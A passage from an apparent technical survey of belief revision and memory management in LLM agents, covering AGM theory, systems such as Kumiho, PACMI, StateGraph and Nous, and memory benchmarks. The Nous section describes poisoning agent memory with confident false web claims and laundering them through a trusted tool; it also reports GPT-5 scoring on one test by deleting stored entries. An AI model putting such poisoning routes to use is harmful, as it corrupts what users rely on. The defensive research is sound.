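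- **Expansion**, $K + A$, adds the sentence $A$ and its consequences and removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, $K \div A$, removes enough that $A$ no longer follows.
- **Revision**, $K * A$, adds $A$ and removes whatever conflicts with it.

AGM has six basic conditions, or postulates, for revision:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result includes all its own consequences | $K*A = \mathrm{Cn}(K*A)$ |
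| Success | The agent accepts the new sentence | $A \in K*A$ |
| Inclusion | The agent gains only the new sentence and what follows from it and the old beliefs | $K*A \subseteq K+A$ |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing | If $\neg A \notin K$, then $K+A \subseteq K*A$ |
| Consistency | The result has no contradictions unless the new sentence contradicts itself | If $A$ is consistent, so is $K*A$ |
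| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences have the same effect | If $\mathrm{Cn}(\{A\}) = \mathrm{Cn}(\{B\})$, then $K*A = K*B$ |

Two further postulates cover revision by two sentences together. They require $K*(A \wedge B) \subseteq (K*A)+B$, and the reverse inclusion if $B$ doesn't conflict with $K*A$.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

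$$K * A = (K \div \neg A) + A$$

To accept a new sentence, the agent first gives up enough to stop believing its opposite, then adds the sentence.

Suppose the billing agent believes that the server is in region A and that a server has only one location. These beliefs imply that the server isn't in region B. When the agent learns that the server is in region B, the Levi identity requires it to stop believing that it isn't before adding the new belief. AGM permits the agent to do this by giving up either region A or the one-location rule. The agent needs a ranking of its beliefs, called an entrenchment ordering, that puts the general rule above the particular location. It then gives up region A and adds region B.

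The postulates don't require the agent to give up the 5-millisecond estimate. The estimate followed from the March beliefs, so it was in $K$ with the same standing as any other belief, and it doesn't contradict region B. An agent that changes as little as possible might well keep it.

A later version of the theory, developed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, instead uses a belief base, a finite list of the sentences the agent has explicitly stored. If the base has the two locations and the rule about delays within a region, removing region A also removes the estimate, because it no longer follows from the list, unless the base also has the April measurement to support it. But LLM agents usually save their conclusions as separate entries, so "5 milliseconds" stays on the list after region A is removed. The agent then needs Doyle's recorded justifications to detect that the estimate has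 lost its support.

Both theories are hard to apply at scale. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. They add that AGM offers little guidance on where the ranking of beliefs should come from.

### AGM in a graph database

Kumiho avoids most of the computation by using a very simple logic. Each item in its graph, such as the billing server's location, has a series of versions that never change. Movable tags mark the versions that count as current beliefs. To revise an item, Kumiho creates a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the "current" tag to the new version. To withdraw a belief (contraction), it removes tags or deprecates the item.

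Entries can also have "depends on" links. In Park's worked example, a design agent has chosen an earth-tone palette because a client prefers warm colors. When the client switches to cool colors, a search along these links finds the palette. For the billing server, the same search could find the estimate and the script. The search doesn't withdraw them, so the agent still has to decide what to do.

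Park argues that these operations satisfy the postulates from success to extensionality, in forms suited to belief bases, and reports that the software passed all 49 test scenarios. The consistency result is limited because Kumiho's logic treats all stored statements as independent, so "the billing server is in region A" and "the invoicing host is in region B" can't contradict each other by definition. The logic also can't express a general limit such as one location per server. Park acknowledges these restrictions and defends them as a trade-off for a logic that is easy to work with.

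Park's claim that Kumiho satisfies Hansson's relevance postulate also doesn't fully hold. The postulate allows an agent to remove a belief during contraction only if that belief helped to imply the one it is giving up. Suppose a single version of the billing item records both the server's location and the operations team's phone number. If the agent withdraws the location, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version, so the phone number goes too. Park concedes that restoring a belief like the phone number wouldn't bring the location back, but counts it as relevant because the two were stored together, whereas Hansson's postulate requires a logical connection. Storing one fact per item, which Kumiho also supports, would solve the problem.

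Park rejects a different AGM postulate, recovery, under which removing a belief and adding it back restores everything, or $K \subseteq (K \div A) + A$. In Kumiho, adding the location back wouldn't restore the phone number. An engineer who wants both can move the tag back to the old version, and the tag history records that step. Rejecting recovery seems reasonable, and logicians had criticized the postulate long before Kumiho.

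Kumiho has no complete ranking of beliefs either. Park suggests that different types of entry may need different rules. The latest statement could take precedence for preferences, the better-supported one for facts, and the one with the higher confidence score for inferences. That would prevent an offhand chat remark about the billing server from overriding the inventory just because it came later.

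### Withdrawing dependent entries

PACMI and StateGraph, two systems from largely the same research team, do more than list the dependent entries. They change their status automatically.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give every memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence arrives, PACMI follows these steps:

1. It selects up to six related memories, and a model labels how the new evidence relates to each (for example, "update", "contradict" or "unrelated").
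2. A program checks the labels against fixed constraints. Only an update or a contradiction can directly replace a memory.
3. The program follows dependency links outward from each replaced memory. A memory that the old fact supported now needs verification, and a decision that used that memory becomes historical only.
4. If two paths lead to the same memory, it gets the state further from active.

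After the April notice, the region A entry would be marked as superseded, the 5-millisecond estimate as needing verification, and the web shop's time limit as historical only. PACMI favors active memories in searches about the present, and superseded and historical ones in searches about the past. It also checks whether a question assumes something outdated, as "Which region A status page should I check for billing?" does, and if so gives the model the old and new facts.

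PACMI correctly answered 99% of 300 questions about 100 invented cases. The best alternative, modeled on A-MEM, which links related notes, got 90%. Most of the advantage came from the check for outdated assumptions. Without it, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption, compared with 3 for the full system. Removing the step that follows dependency links increased errors on all 300 questions from 3 to 11, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.057).

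That step had little to do in the test. Each case had only six old memories, and the model usually saw five entries, including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. The researchers also supplied the dependency links, and every linked memory in the test needed to change. PACMI has no step that looks for a second reason, so it would send the estimate for verification even after the 21 April measurement.

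StateGraph addresses both problems. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, have a model find the dependencies in the agent's history. The system first proposes pairs of entries that may be connected, for example because they concern the same task or the agent used one to produce the other. It then asks the model whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the second entry would fail, weak if the first contributes to the second but isn't essential, and absent if the second is unaffected.

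When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the links and looks for other support at each one:

| Dependency | Other support? | Result for the dependent entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Stale, or needs recomputing |
| Strict | Yes | Stays current |
| Weak | No | Uncertain |
| Weak | Yes | Stays current |

A weak dependency never passes the change on, and a planned action that relies on an outdated fact goes back for replanning. In the running example, the estimate has a strict dependency on region A, but the later measurement supports it separately, so StateGraph should keep the estimate. The script has no other support, so it becomes stale.

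The researchers wrote 50 cases to test whether systems withdraw the entries affected by a change, including some with chains of three or more dependencies. They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of its withdrawals that were correct with the share of the necessary withdrawals it made. StateGraph scored 79.5, while their rebuilt version of CUPMem, a system from the *STALE* paper, scored 64.3. StateGraph's lead was 6.9 points for entries one step away from the change and 26 points for those at least three steps away. Adding StateGraph's method to Mem0 raised Mem0's score from 49.8 to 63.6.

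Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed. Over-invalidation measures how often a system withdraws entries that it should keep.

| Version of StateGraph | F1 | Over-invalidation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.5 | 5.2% |
| Without the "would it still hold?" question | 65.9 | 19.0% |
| Without the search for other support | 68.2 | 21.0% |
| Marks every entry it reaches as stale | 62.8 | 25.0% |
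| Doesn't follow links | 45.6 | 7.0% |

A system that withdraws everything connected to a changed fact therefore does a lot of damage, though less than one that withdraws only the fact itself. The exact figures are uncertain because each chain length had only 10 to 15 cases and the researchers no longer know how many times they ran each version.

Finding dependencies remains difficult. StateGraph's first stage proposed only 62.5% of those the researchers had identified. A dependency missed at this stage is like the missing link between the billing agent's location record and its script, and no later rule can repair it.

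### Limiting the influence of weak sources

AGM's success postulate requires an agent to accept every new sentence. That would be dangerous for an agent that reads web pages, since anyone can publish a page claiming that the billing server is in region C. Logicians have since studied versions of AGM that can reject new information, but these still need a way to decide which inputs to trust.

Nous gives each new claim a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible value. It multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the claim if that value were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The likelihood is $r$ for the value in the claim, and the remaining $1-r$ is divided equally among the other values.

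Singh first had a model judge a claim's reliability from its wording, so that "confirmed" counted for more than "I think". This can work well when people express doubt honestly. On invented scenarios where confidence usually matched the truth, Nous identified the current value every time, while keeping the latest claim was right 67% of the time. But attackers can also write confidently, and false claims in an authoritative style received an average reliability of 0.96.

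Nous therefore sets a ceiling for each source and takes the lower of two scores:

$$r = \min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{confidence of the wording})$$

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the billing server is in region B, with region A as the only alternative. A web page confidently puts it in region A. If Nous used the wording alone, with $r = 0.96$, the probability of region A would rise from 5% to

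$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.05}{0.96 \times 0.05 + 0.04 \times 0.95} \approx 56\%$$

One sentence on a web page would change what the agent believes. If the reliability of web pages is capped at 0.2, the probability that the claim is true falls to about 1.3%. When there are only two possible values, a claim from a source with reliability below 0.5 is evidence for the other value, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker.

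This matches Singh's simulations. Fifty false claims from a source with a reliability ceiling of 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted claims, but they always did in a store that kept the latest or most common value. The protection failed once the source's ceiling rose above about 0.55. It may also depend on the number of possible values. With ten regions, a reliability of 0.2 is higher than the 0.089 left for each of the other nine, so by the same formula the false claim would become more probable with every repetition.

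An attacker can also get around the ceiling through a trusted source. If a trusted tool reads the false web page and repeats its claim, Nous gives the claim the tool's higher ceiling. This attack succeeded every time in the simulation. Keeping the original source's ceiling stopped it, but Singh leaves the difficult work of tracking sources through every tool to future research.

The ceiling also blocks true corrections. When accurate updates came from a source with a ceiling of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If the billing agent learned of the April move only from a forwarded message on a low-trust channel, it could keep deploying to region A.

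Complex update rules may be unnecessary for ordinary conversations. On part of LoCoMo, replacing Nous's updates with a rule that always kept the latest value didn't lower accuracy. People in those conversations rarely contradict a reliable statement with an unreliable one.

### Strict rules and wrong judgments

AGM applies to sentences whose logical relations are known, but an agent starts with prose, so a model has to decide what each passage means before any rule can apply. Park notes that an agent may store the same belief under different names or in different words on different occasions. Kumiho's guarantees apply only after the agent has chosen how to name and word a belief.

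Strict rules can make the effects of a mistake worse. Suppose the model confuses the billing server with the test server and records a move to region C. Following the rules, the program replaces the correct location, withdraws the delay estimate and blocks the deployment script. In a wiki without rules, the same mistake might affect only one line.

StateGraph is exposed to this risk at several stages, because the same model identifies the dependencies, tests them and looks for other support. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warn that the model's errors at these stages may be correlated, so a later check can repeat an earlier mistake. People find some of these judgments difficult too. Two annotators who labeled the same cases agreed perfectly on the length of each chain but only moderately on the type of dependency (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

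Even a correct withdrawal may not remove a belief from the agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its explicit memory, retrieved text, summaries and model weights. If a summary in the context window still places billing in region A, superseding the entry in the store won't change the summary.

These problems are a reason to make withdrawals reversible. PACMI, StateGraph and Kumiho all keep the old text, so an engineer can restore an entry that the system withdrew by mistake. In PACMI's tests, a system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them.

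The right response to an uncertain judgment also depends on the agent's next action. If the model's output indicates that the billing server may have moved, the program can require a new inventory query before the next deployment, since a missed move could send the new release to the wrong machine. A false alarm adds only one query.

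## What happens when a stored fact changes

Once the billing server has moved, the agent's memory has to meet four demands:

- Return the new value. If someone asks where the billing server is, the agent should answer "region B".
- Stop using the old value. The agent shouldn't check region A's status page when payments fail, even if nobody has asked about the location.
- Update what depended on it. If the April notice gives the server's new address, the deployment script should use that address.
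- Admit when an answer has become unknown. Until somebody measures the delay to region B, the agent should say that it doesn't know how long a billing request takes.

An agent can give the new value when asked directly and still rely on the old one elsewhere. For example, it might answer "region B" but recommend region A's status page. In their tests of PACMI, Wang and colleagues therefore gave separate grades for correctness, reuse of stale memories and resistance to outdated assumptions. They didn't count an answer as reuse if it mentioned an old value only for contrast.

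### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer can come from storage (the entry is missing or wrong), from retrieval (the search missed it), or from use (the model read the right entry and still gave the wrong answer). Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a test called AgingBench that helps tell these apart. It asks the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own memory as usual.
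2. A perfect search returns the stored entries that contain the answer, along with competing entries such as old values.
3. The model receives the relevant passages from the original history, again with their competitors.

Suppose an agent scores 40% with its own search, 55% with a perfect search and 80% when given the history. Retrieval then accounts for 15 points of the loss, storage for 25, and failure to use the information for the remaining 20. Zhu and colleagues treat such a split as a guide to what to repair, not as a complete causal explanation.

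One study followed agents over 50 to 200 sessions, using ten memory systems and six models. It calls the decline in reliability "aging" and divides it into four kinds: details lost through rewriting, similar entries that crowd out the right one, failure to keep up with changed facts, and damage from maintenance, such as replacing the model that manages the memory.

The agents had particular trouble with questions about a fact's history, such as what its previous value was or how many times it had changed. Accuracy on these questions collapsed as updates accumulated, even when the model had the full history in its context window, so better storage or search can't fix the problem. A stronger model improved only the stages it carried out itself.

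### Old and new values side by side

*StaleBench* includes an unusually clean test of how models use the facts a search returns. It has 468 questions about real facts that changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. The same search method was used on two stores, and for each question it put the same current statement first. One store kept every old version, so old values could fill the next four results, while the other overwrote them. The table shows the share of questions that each of two models answered correctly from the five results.

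| Store | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, with dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every version | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Keeps only the latest | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the old versions of a fact made the model's answers much worse, even though the correct answer was at the top of the list. Adding the year to each statement almost eliminated this effect. A store can therefore keep its history safely if it also gives the model reliable dates. Neither of the two Mem0 releases in the study returned such dates.

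Graphiti, by contrast, had a retrieval problem. It correctly marked old facts as out of date in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search did not use those marks. When the search put valid facts first, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single outdated statement. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When the four were the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the old value.

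The old values in this test often matched the real world. For example, the statements first named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and then changed the author to Thomas Kyd. Some of the errors may therefore come from the models' general knowledge. An agent would have no such knowledge about a private billing server.

### When an outdated memory is worse than none

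*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that has to pick the right tool for each type of job. Each run had 160 tasks, and for one stretch of 40, the correct tool changed without notice. The simulation ran without a language model, so differences in the results come from how each memory handled the change.

| Memory | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only | 21.0% |
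| Last-write-wins | 21.0% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Last-write-wins keeps only the latest value for each subject, but it failed to adapt in this test because it recorded a tool only after the tool had worked. After the reversal, the old tool failed, so the agent recorded nothing, kept the old entry and tried the same tool again. An agent with no memory did better because it had no old entry to follow.

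The billing agent could have the same problem if it recorded only successful deployments. After 30 April, every deployment to region A would fail, so the March address would stay in the store.

TEPA also counts failures. If an entry has led to $s$ successes and $f$ failures, TEPA estimates its reliability as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA revokes an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if the success rate over recent results falls below 0.34. Revoked entries go into an archive that ordinary searches don't cover. An entry with ten successes would need 25 failures before $q$ fell below 0.3, so TEPA relies on the rule about recent results to respond quickly. It made about two errors in the 40 tasks, mostly right after the reversal. Without revocation, its success rate was 21.1%.

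Revocation did no better than overwriting when the agent learned the new value directly. On questions about explicitly updated facts, TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 89.0%, against 58.3% for append-only memory. Overwriting may therefore be enough when a notice announces the change. In a test on changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that also checked new entries before using them did about as well overall as an agent with no memory. It prevented the harm from stale preferences but added no clear benefit.

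TEPA also requires information about which entries concern the same thing. The tests supplied this information, and when 20% of it was wrong, success during the reversal fell to 77.7%. On the longest histories, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35% correctly.

### Following the consequences

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for facts that depend on other facts. It uses 100 generated histories of about 35,000 tokens each, half about someone's daily life and half about a software project. Most of each history is unrelated conversation. The names are invented, so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

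One test item works like this:

1. The user explains that they commute by bike because of where they live, a neighborhood called Zaravel Heights. After any move, they would take the subway instead.
2. The researchers ask how the user gets to work. The system must answer "bike", which shows that it has the original fact.
3. In a later session, the user says that they have moved.
4. The researchers ask again. The user never said that they now take the subway, but it follows from the earlier rule, so "subway" is the only correct answer.

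One system replied, "You bike to work."

*MEME* calls this kind of question Cascade. In another kind, called Absence, the user says that the commute depends on where they live but doesn't say how a move would change it. After the move, the system should answer that the commute is unknown. It gets credit only if it had the old answer, so a system that never stored the commute can't pass by giving the same response.

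The researchers tested three types of memory, with two systems of each type. BM25 and embedding search used the raw text. Mem0 and Graphiti had a model extract facts. The other two had a model maintain either a single text file or a wiki based on Karpathy's proposal. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, did all the maintenance and answering.

| System | Repeat a fact exactly | List past values in order | Stop reporting a deleted fact | Cascade | Absence |
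|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 16% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 96% | 46% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 43% | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 3% | 4% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Single file | 94% | 77% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Wiki | 11% | 27% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Average | 62% | 35% | 17% | 3% | 2% |

Jung and colleagues reported averages of 2.9% for Cascade and 1.4% for Absence in their ICML abstract. The figures in the table come from a revised version that excludes ten mislabeled Absence questions.

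Four of the systems retrieved unchanged facts reasonably well, so their near-zero scores on Cascade and Absence reflect a specific weakness in handling change. Graphiti and the wiki did badly on almost everything, so their scores are weaker evidence of that problem. The questions are answerable, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across all the tasks when it received only the relevant facts. But GPT-4.1-mini scored 3% on both Cascade and Absence when it read the whole transcript, so we can't attribute all of the failures to the memory systems.

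The researchers traced one Cascade question through all six systems to locate the failures. Every system had stored the rule and the change, but BM25, Graphiti, the single-file agent and the wiki failed to retrieve the change. Embedding search and Mem0 retrieved it, but the model still gave the old answer.

One prompt told the model to find the rule, check whether its source had changed, and then answer. It raised embedding search's scores to 34% on Cascade and 42% on Absence, while Mem0 reached 12% and 38%. The prompt barely helped systems whose searches had missed the change, and it made answers to simple questions worse. It also gives the model the procedure that *MEME* is meant to test.

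### The configuration that narrowed the gap

The biggest improvement came from having Claude Opus 4.7 maintain the single text file. On a subset of 20 histories, this raised Cascade from 0% to 32% and Absence from 8% to 60%.

Opus wrote each dependency between facts on its own line, such as a note that if the user's health condition changes, their exercise routine becomes yoga twice a week. When the user later reported the change, Opus looked for the notes that applied and wrote the new routine into the file. If no rule gave a replacement, it removed the dependent facts and noted that the user needed to confirm them. The model that answered questions could read the result without working out the consequences itself.

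The same model barely helped Mem0 or Graphiti, where Cascade scores stayed between 0% and 3%. Both systems break conversations into separate facts and lose the conditional wording. A stronger model can't fix this, because the storage format has no place to record the conditions.

With this improvement, the cost per history rose from about 6.5 cents to $1.52, roughly 23 times as much. The figure in the ICML abstract is about 70 times. Opus also paraphrased and reorganized the file so freely that exact recall fell from 95% to 60%, and the share of correct lists of past values fell from 70% to 20%.

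GPT-5 reached 28% on Absence for a worse reason. It kept shortening the file, in one case from 4,440 characters to 236, and deleted the entry about the user's commute along with 31 others. When the researchers asked about the commute, GPT-5 correctly said it didn't know. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent recognized that an answer had become uncertain or had simply deleted the information.

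### Changes that nobody announces

In *MEME*, the user states the dependency. Chao and colleagues left it out in *STALE*, so a system has to infer from a broken leg that the user no longer cycles to work. They wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three questions about each. For the cyclist, these were:

- Does the user still commute by bike?
- Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
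- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the ordinary models, with 55.2% overall. When the new information concerned the same attribute as the old, such as a new apartment in another city, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the questions worded as if the old fact were still true. When the change affected a different attribute, as with the broken leg, the scores were 69% and 14%. A model can therefore recognize that a fact is outdated and still go along with a user who assumes it is true.

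Some scenarios require a large inference from indirect evidence. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the system should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. A careful assistant might reasonably ask whether the user has moved before assuming so.

LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems at 17.8%, failed in both storage and use. When new evidence arrived, its search found the old entry 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so old and new entries stayed in memory together. For questions that assumed the old fact, the search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the system still failed in 99% of those cases.

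When new evidence arrives, the researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, decides whether each related entry should stay, become stale, be replaced or count as unknown. It also checks other parts of the user's life that the change might affect. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the history. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions with outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests like the commute plan, CUPMem scored 32% to 43%, below Gemini's 55% to 71%, because marking an entry as stale doesn't ensure that the model plans around the new facts.

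### When the answer should stay the same

A belief can lose one reason and still have another. For example, a measurement taken after the move can support the 5-millisecond estimate even though the original reason for it is gone. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models on this kind of case in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*

In the simplest task, the model picks the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

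All ten models answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterward, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Some excluded the candidate who had lost priority instead of comparing all three scores. When the models wrote a short explanation before answering, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%.

The models failed to use evidence that was all still in the conversation. This is the opposite of the usual error in *STALE*, where models held on to beliefs they should have dropped. The errors may differ because an explicit withdrawal prompts models to change their answer, while an indirect change does not.

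When the answer should stay the same, telling the models to review the remaining evidence added an average of only 3.2 percentage points across four sets of tasks. Fine-tuning helped much more on the type of task the models had trained on, but its gains on other types were modest and uneven.

The study didn't involve a memory store, and larger models may do better than the ones it tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters. But an agent with a similar weakness would discard good entries whenever someone corrected a related one. StateGraph looks for other support once, when the fact changes, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the check each time someone asks how long a billing request takes.

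## Recall and cost in side-by-side tests

Broad comparisons of memory systems mostly use LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryArena, which measure how well an agent recalls or uses what happened in earlier sessions.

### What the benchmarks ask

Each of LoCoMo's ten long conversations is between two people. One question is "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?", and the reference answer is "7 May 2023". Other questions require combining several facts, working out dates, or adding general knowledge to what the speakers said.

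LongMemEval uses conversations between a user and an assistant, and mixes the sessions that contain the answer with irrelevant ones. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark's six types of question, which cover facts the user stated, things the assistant said, the user's preferences, facts spread over several sessions, dates and durations, and facts that changed.

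*MemoryArena* (2026) tests whether an agent can act on what it remembers. Its tasks run over several sessions, and later parts depend on information from earlier ones. According to *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), an agent may have to buy products that are compatible with each other, keep track of a group's travel preferences, combine findings from several web searches, or reuse a procedure in formal reasoning. The main score is the share of tasks the agent completes.

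For the two conversation benchmarks, researchers either ask another model to judge each answer or count the words it shares with the reference. The usual word count is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, show how this works for the question about Caroline:

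| Answer | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | Yes | 0.38 |
| May 7, 2023 | Yes | 0.86 |
| 8 May 2023 | No | 0.67 |

The wrong date scores higher than the correct sentence because only 3 of the sentence's 13 words and punctuation marks match the reference answer. Wu and colleagues therefore shortened every answer before scoring it. This raised Zep's F1 on LoCoMo from 35.9 to 42.9, but A-MEM's only from 26.9 to 27.6.

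Model judges make different mistakes. In one case, a user had said that their astronomy course still treats Pluto as a planet. The judge rejected the correct answer, "planet", because Pluto is officially a dwarf planet.

### No overall winner

In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou and colleagues tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets. They added two baselines, one that gave the model the full history and one that searched that history with embeddings. Two of the researchers work at the company MemTensor and helped create MemOS, one of the 12 systems.

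The best-performing system varied by task. Zep had the highest judged accuracy on LongMemEval, at 48.0%. MemOS had the highest exact-match rate on LoCoMo, though it was only 11.5%. On DB-Bench, where an agent makes a series of changes to a database, the full history produced the most exact matches (48.2%). MemoChat, which keeps notes on each topic along with the original messages, completed the most tasks (55.4%). The right database command often depends on the earlier commands and their order, and a list of extracted facts can lose that order.

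Zep also did best on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts. Its answers contained the exact reference wording 44.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% when the model read the full history. These percentages suggest there were 45 questions, with about 20 correct answers using Zep and 9 using the full history. The large gap may depend on the model and the strict scoring. In SOMEM's tests, a model that read the whole history did far better on such questions.

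On LoCoMo, the F1 score of plain embedding search fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the evidence became more distant. Scores for systems with more structure, such as MemOS and the graph system Cognee, fell much less. Embedding search ignores age, so the cause of its drop is unclear. Zhou and colleagues measured distance from the earliest piece of evidence, so questions that need several pieces probably fall into the more distant groups more often. A search that finds only some of the pieces would then do worse on those groups, whatever the age of the evidence.

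Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of distance by moving the same session to different places in LongMemEval's histories. On questions about facts the user had stated, three memory systems scored 10 to 12 points higher when the session was in the last third of the history than when it was in the first. Distance lowered these systems' scores far less than it lowered embedding search's on LoCoMo.

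### Time and tokens

Zhou and colleagues also measured how long the systems took. The times below include each question's share of the time spent building the memory. The relative score averages six measures from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, each rescaled so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 100.

| System | How it organizes memory | Seconds per question | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | Dated facts, added in order | 3.7 | 48.3 |
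| MemTree | Tree of summaries | 15.9 | 63.5 |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 17.9 | 57.7 |
| MemoryOS | Short-, mid- and long-term tiers | 28.6 | 82.0 |
| Mem0 | Separate facts | 35.9 | 21.4 |
| Cognee | Graph | 116.5 | over 84 |
| Zep | Graph with dates | 155.1 | over 84 |

The two graph systems scored highest, but MemoryOS scored nearly as high and took less than a fifth as long as Zep. The researchers attribute the differences in speed to how much of the store each new entry affects. LightMem only adds to its records and MemTree updates one branch of its tree, while the slowest systems reorganize or check much more of their stores.

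Zep probably spends most of its time building the graph. Wu and colleagues found that a search took about half a second, but building the graph for LoCoMo took several hours. The software checks every message against the existing graph, and the number of checks increases as the graph grows. LongMemEval has more than 100 times as much text as LoCoMo, and Zep hadn't finished building its graph after two days, so Wu and colleagues gave it no score on LongMemEval. They used the free software released with the Zep paper, and the commercial service may be faster.

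Build time matters less the more often the agent reads what it has stored. A graph that takes ten hours to build adds six minutes to each of 100 questions, but less than four seconds to each of 10,000. Search delays, however, recur with every question. The graph version of Mem0 took 3.8 seconds to search, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary version, partly because it calls a model during every search.

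### Keeping the original messages

Wu and colleagues reimplemented 12 methods, ran them with the same models, embeddings and a limit of ten search results, and found no overall winner. With Qwen3.5-9B, Zep had the highest F1 on LoCoMo (42.9) and MemTree the highest on LongMemEval (41.2). With the larger Qwen3.5-27B, MemoryOS led on LongMemEval, while on LoCoMo MemOS had the highest F1 and Zep the highest judged accuracy.

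One of their main conclusions is that a system should keep the original messages and show them to the model when it answers. Their evidence comes mostly from comparing systems that differ in many ways, but Zhou and colleagues tested the point directly by changing only what LightMem stored:

| What LightMem stored | LoCoMo, F1 | LongMemEval, answers with the exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original messages | 38.9 | 26.0% |
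| The messages without filler words | 38.6 | 10.7% |
| Summaries | 15.6 | 11.7% |

Light compression did not hurt results on LoCoMo, but it lost more than half of the exact answers on LongMemEval. The large loss from summaries fits the results for SOMEM, which relied more on the original records than on its own pages.

Some systems' recall also depends on who supplied the fact. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, LightMem had the best F1 of any method on facts the user had stated (70.1) but the worst on things the assistant had said (18.3). A billing agent with that weakness would struggle to recall the server's location, because it learns the location from its own inventory query and not from a user.

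### Does a graph help?

Mem0 comes with and without a graph, which makes it a useful test case. Wu and colleagues got mixed results:

| Test | Mem0 | Mem0 with a graph |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, 9B model (F1) | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| LongMemEval, 27B model (F1) | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| LoCoMo, 9B model (F1) | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| LoCoMo, 27B model (F1) | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| MemoryArena, average success rate | 9.1% | 5.5% |

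On LongMemEval with the smaller model, the graph helped with dates, changed facts and facts from several sessions, but the score for things the assistant had said fell from 47.8 to 22.9. Wu and colleagues suggest that the graph version loses information because it extracts only triples. In their own comparison, Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between the two versions.

Wu and colleagues also designed a method that stores memories in a tree of summaries, and tried replacing the tree with a graph. F1 on LoCoMo was 43.4 with the tree, 40.6 with the graph and 39.0 with neither. On questions about time, however, the graph scored 40.1, about the same as the tree and well above the 31.9 with neither. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that a graph helped most with relationships and time, while plain text was better for exact recall.

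A graph system can also do well by returning more text. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* tested memory on 66 questions about 81 research papers, with a model grading the answers out of 10. Graphiti came first with 8.04, ahead of a plain embedding search with 7.22, but it returned about 2.6 million characters per question, compared with 21,000 for the plain search. In a later test that aimed for about 30,000 characters from each system, Graphiti scored 5.27 and the plain search 7.25, even though Graphiti still returned nearly twice as much text. On a second set of papers, the scores were closer, with 7.87 for Graphiti and 8.02 for the plain search.

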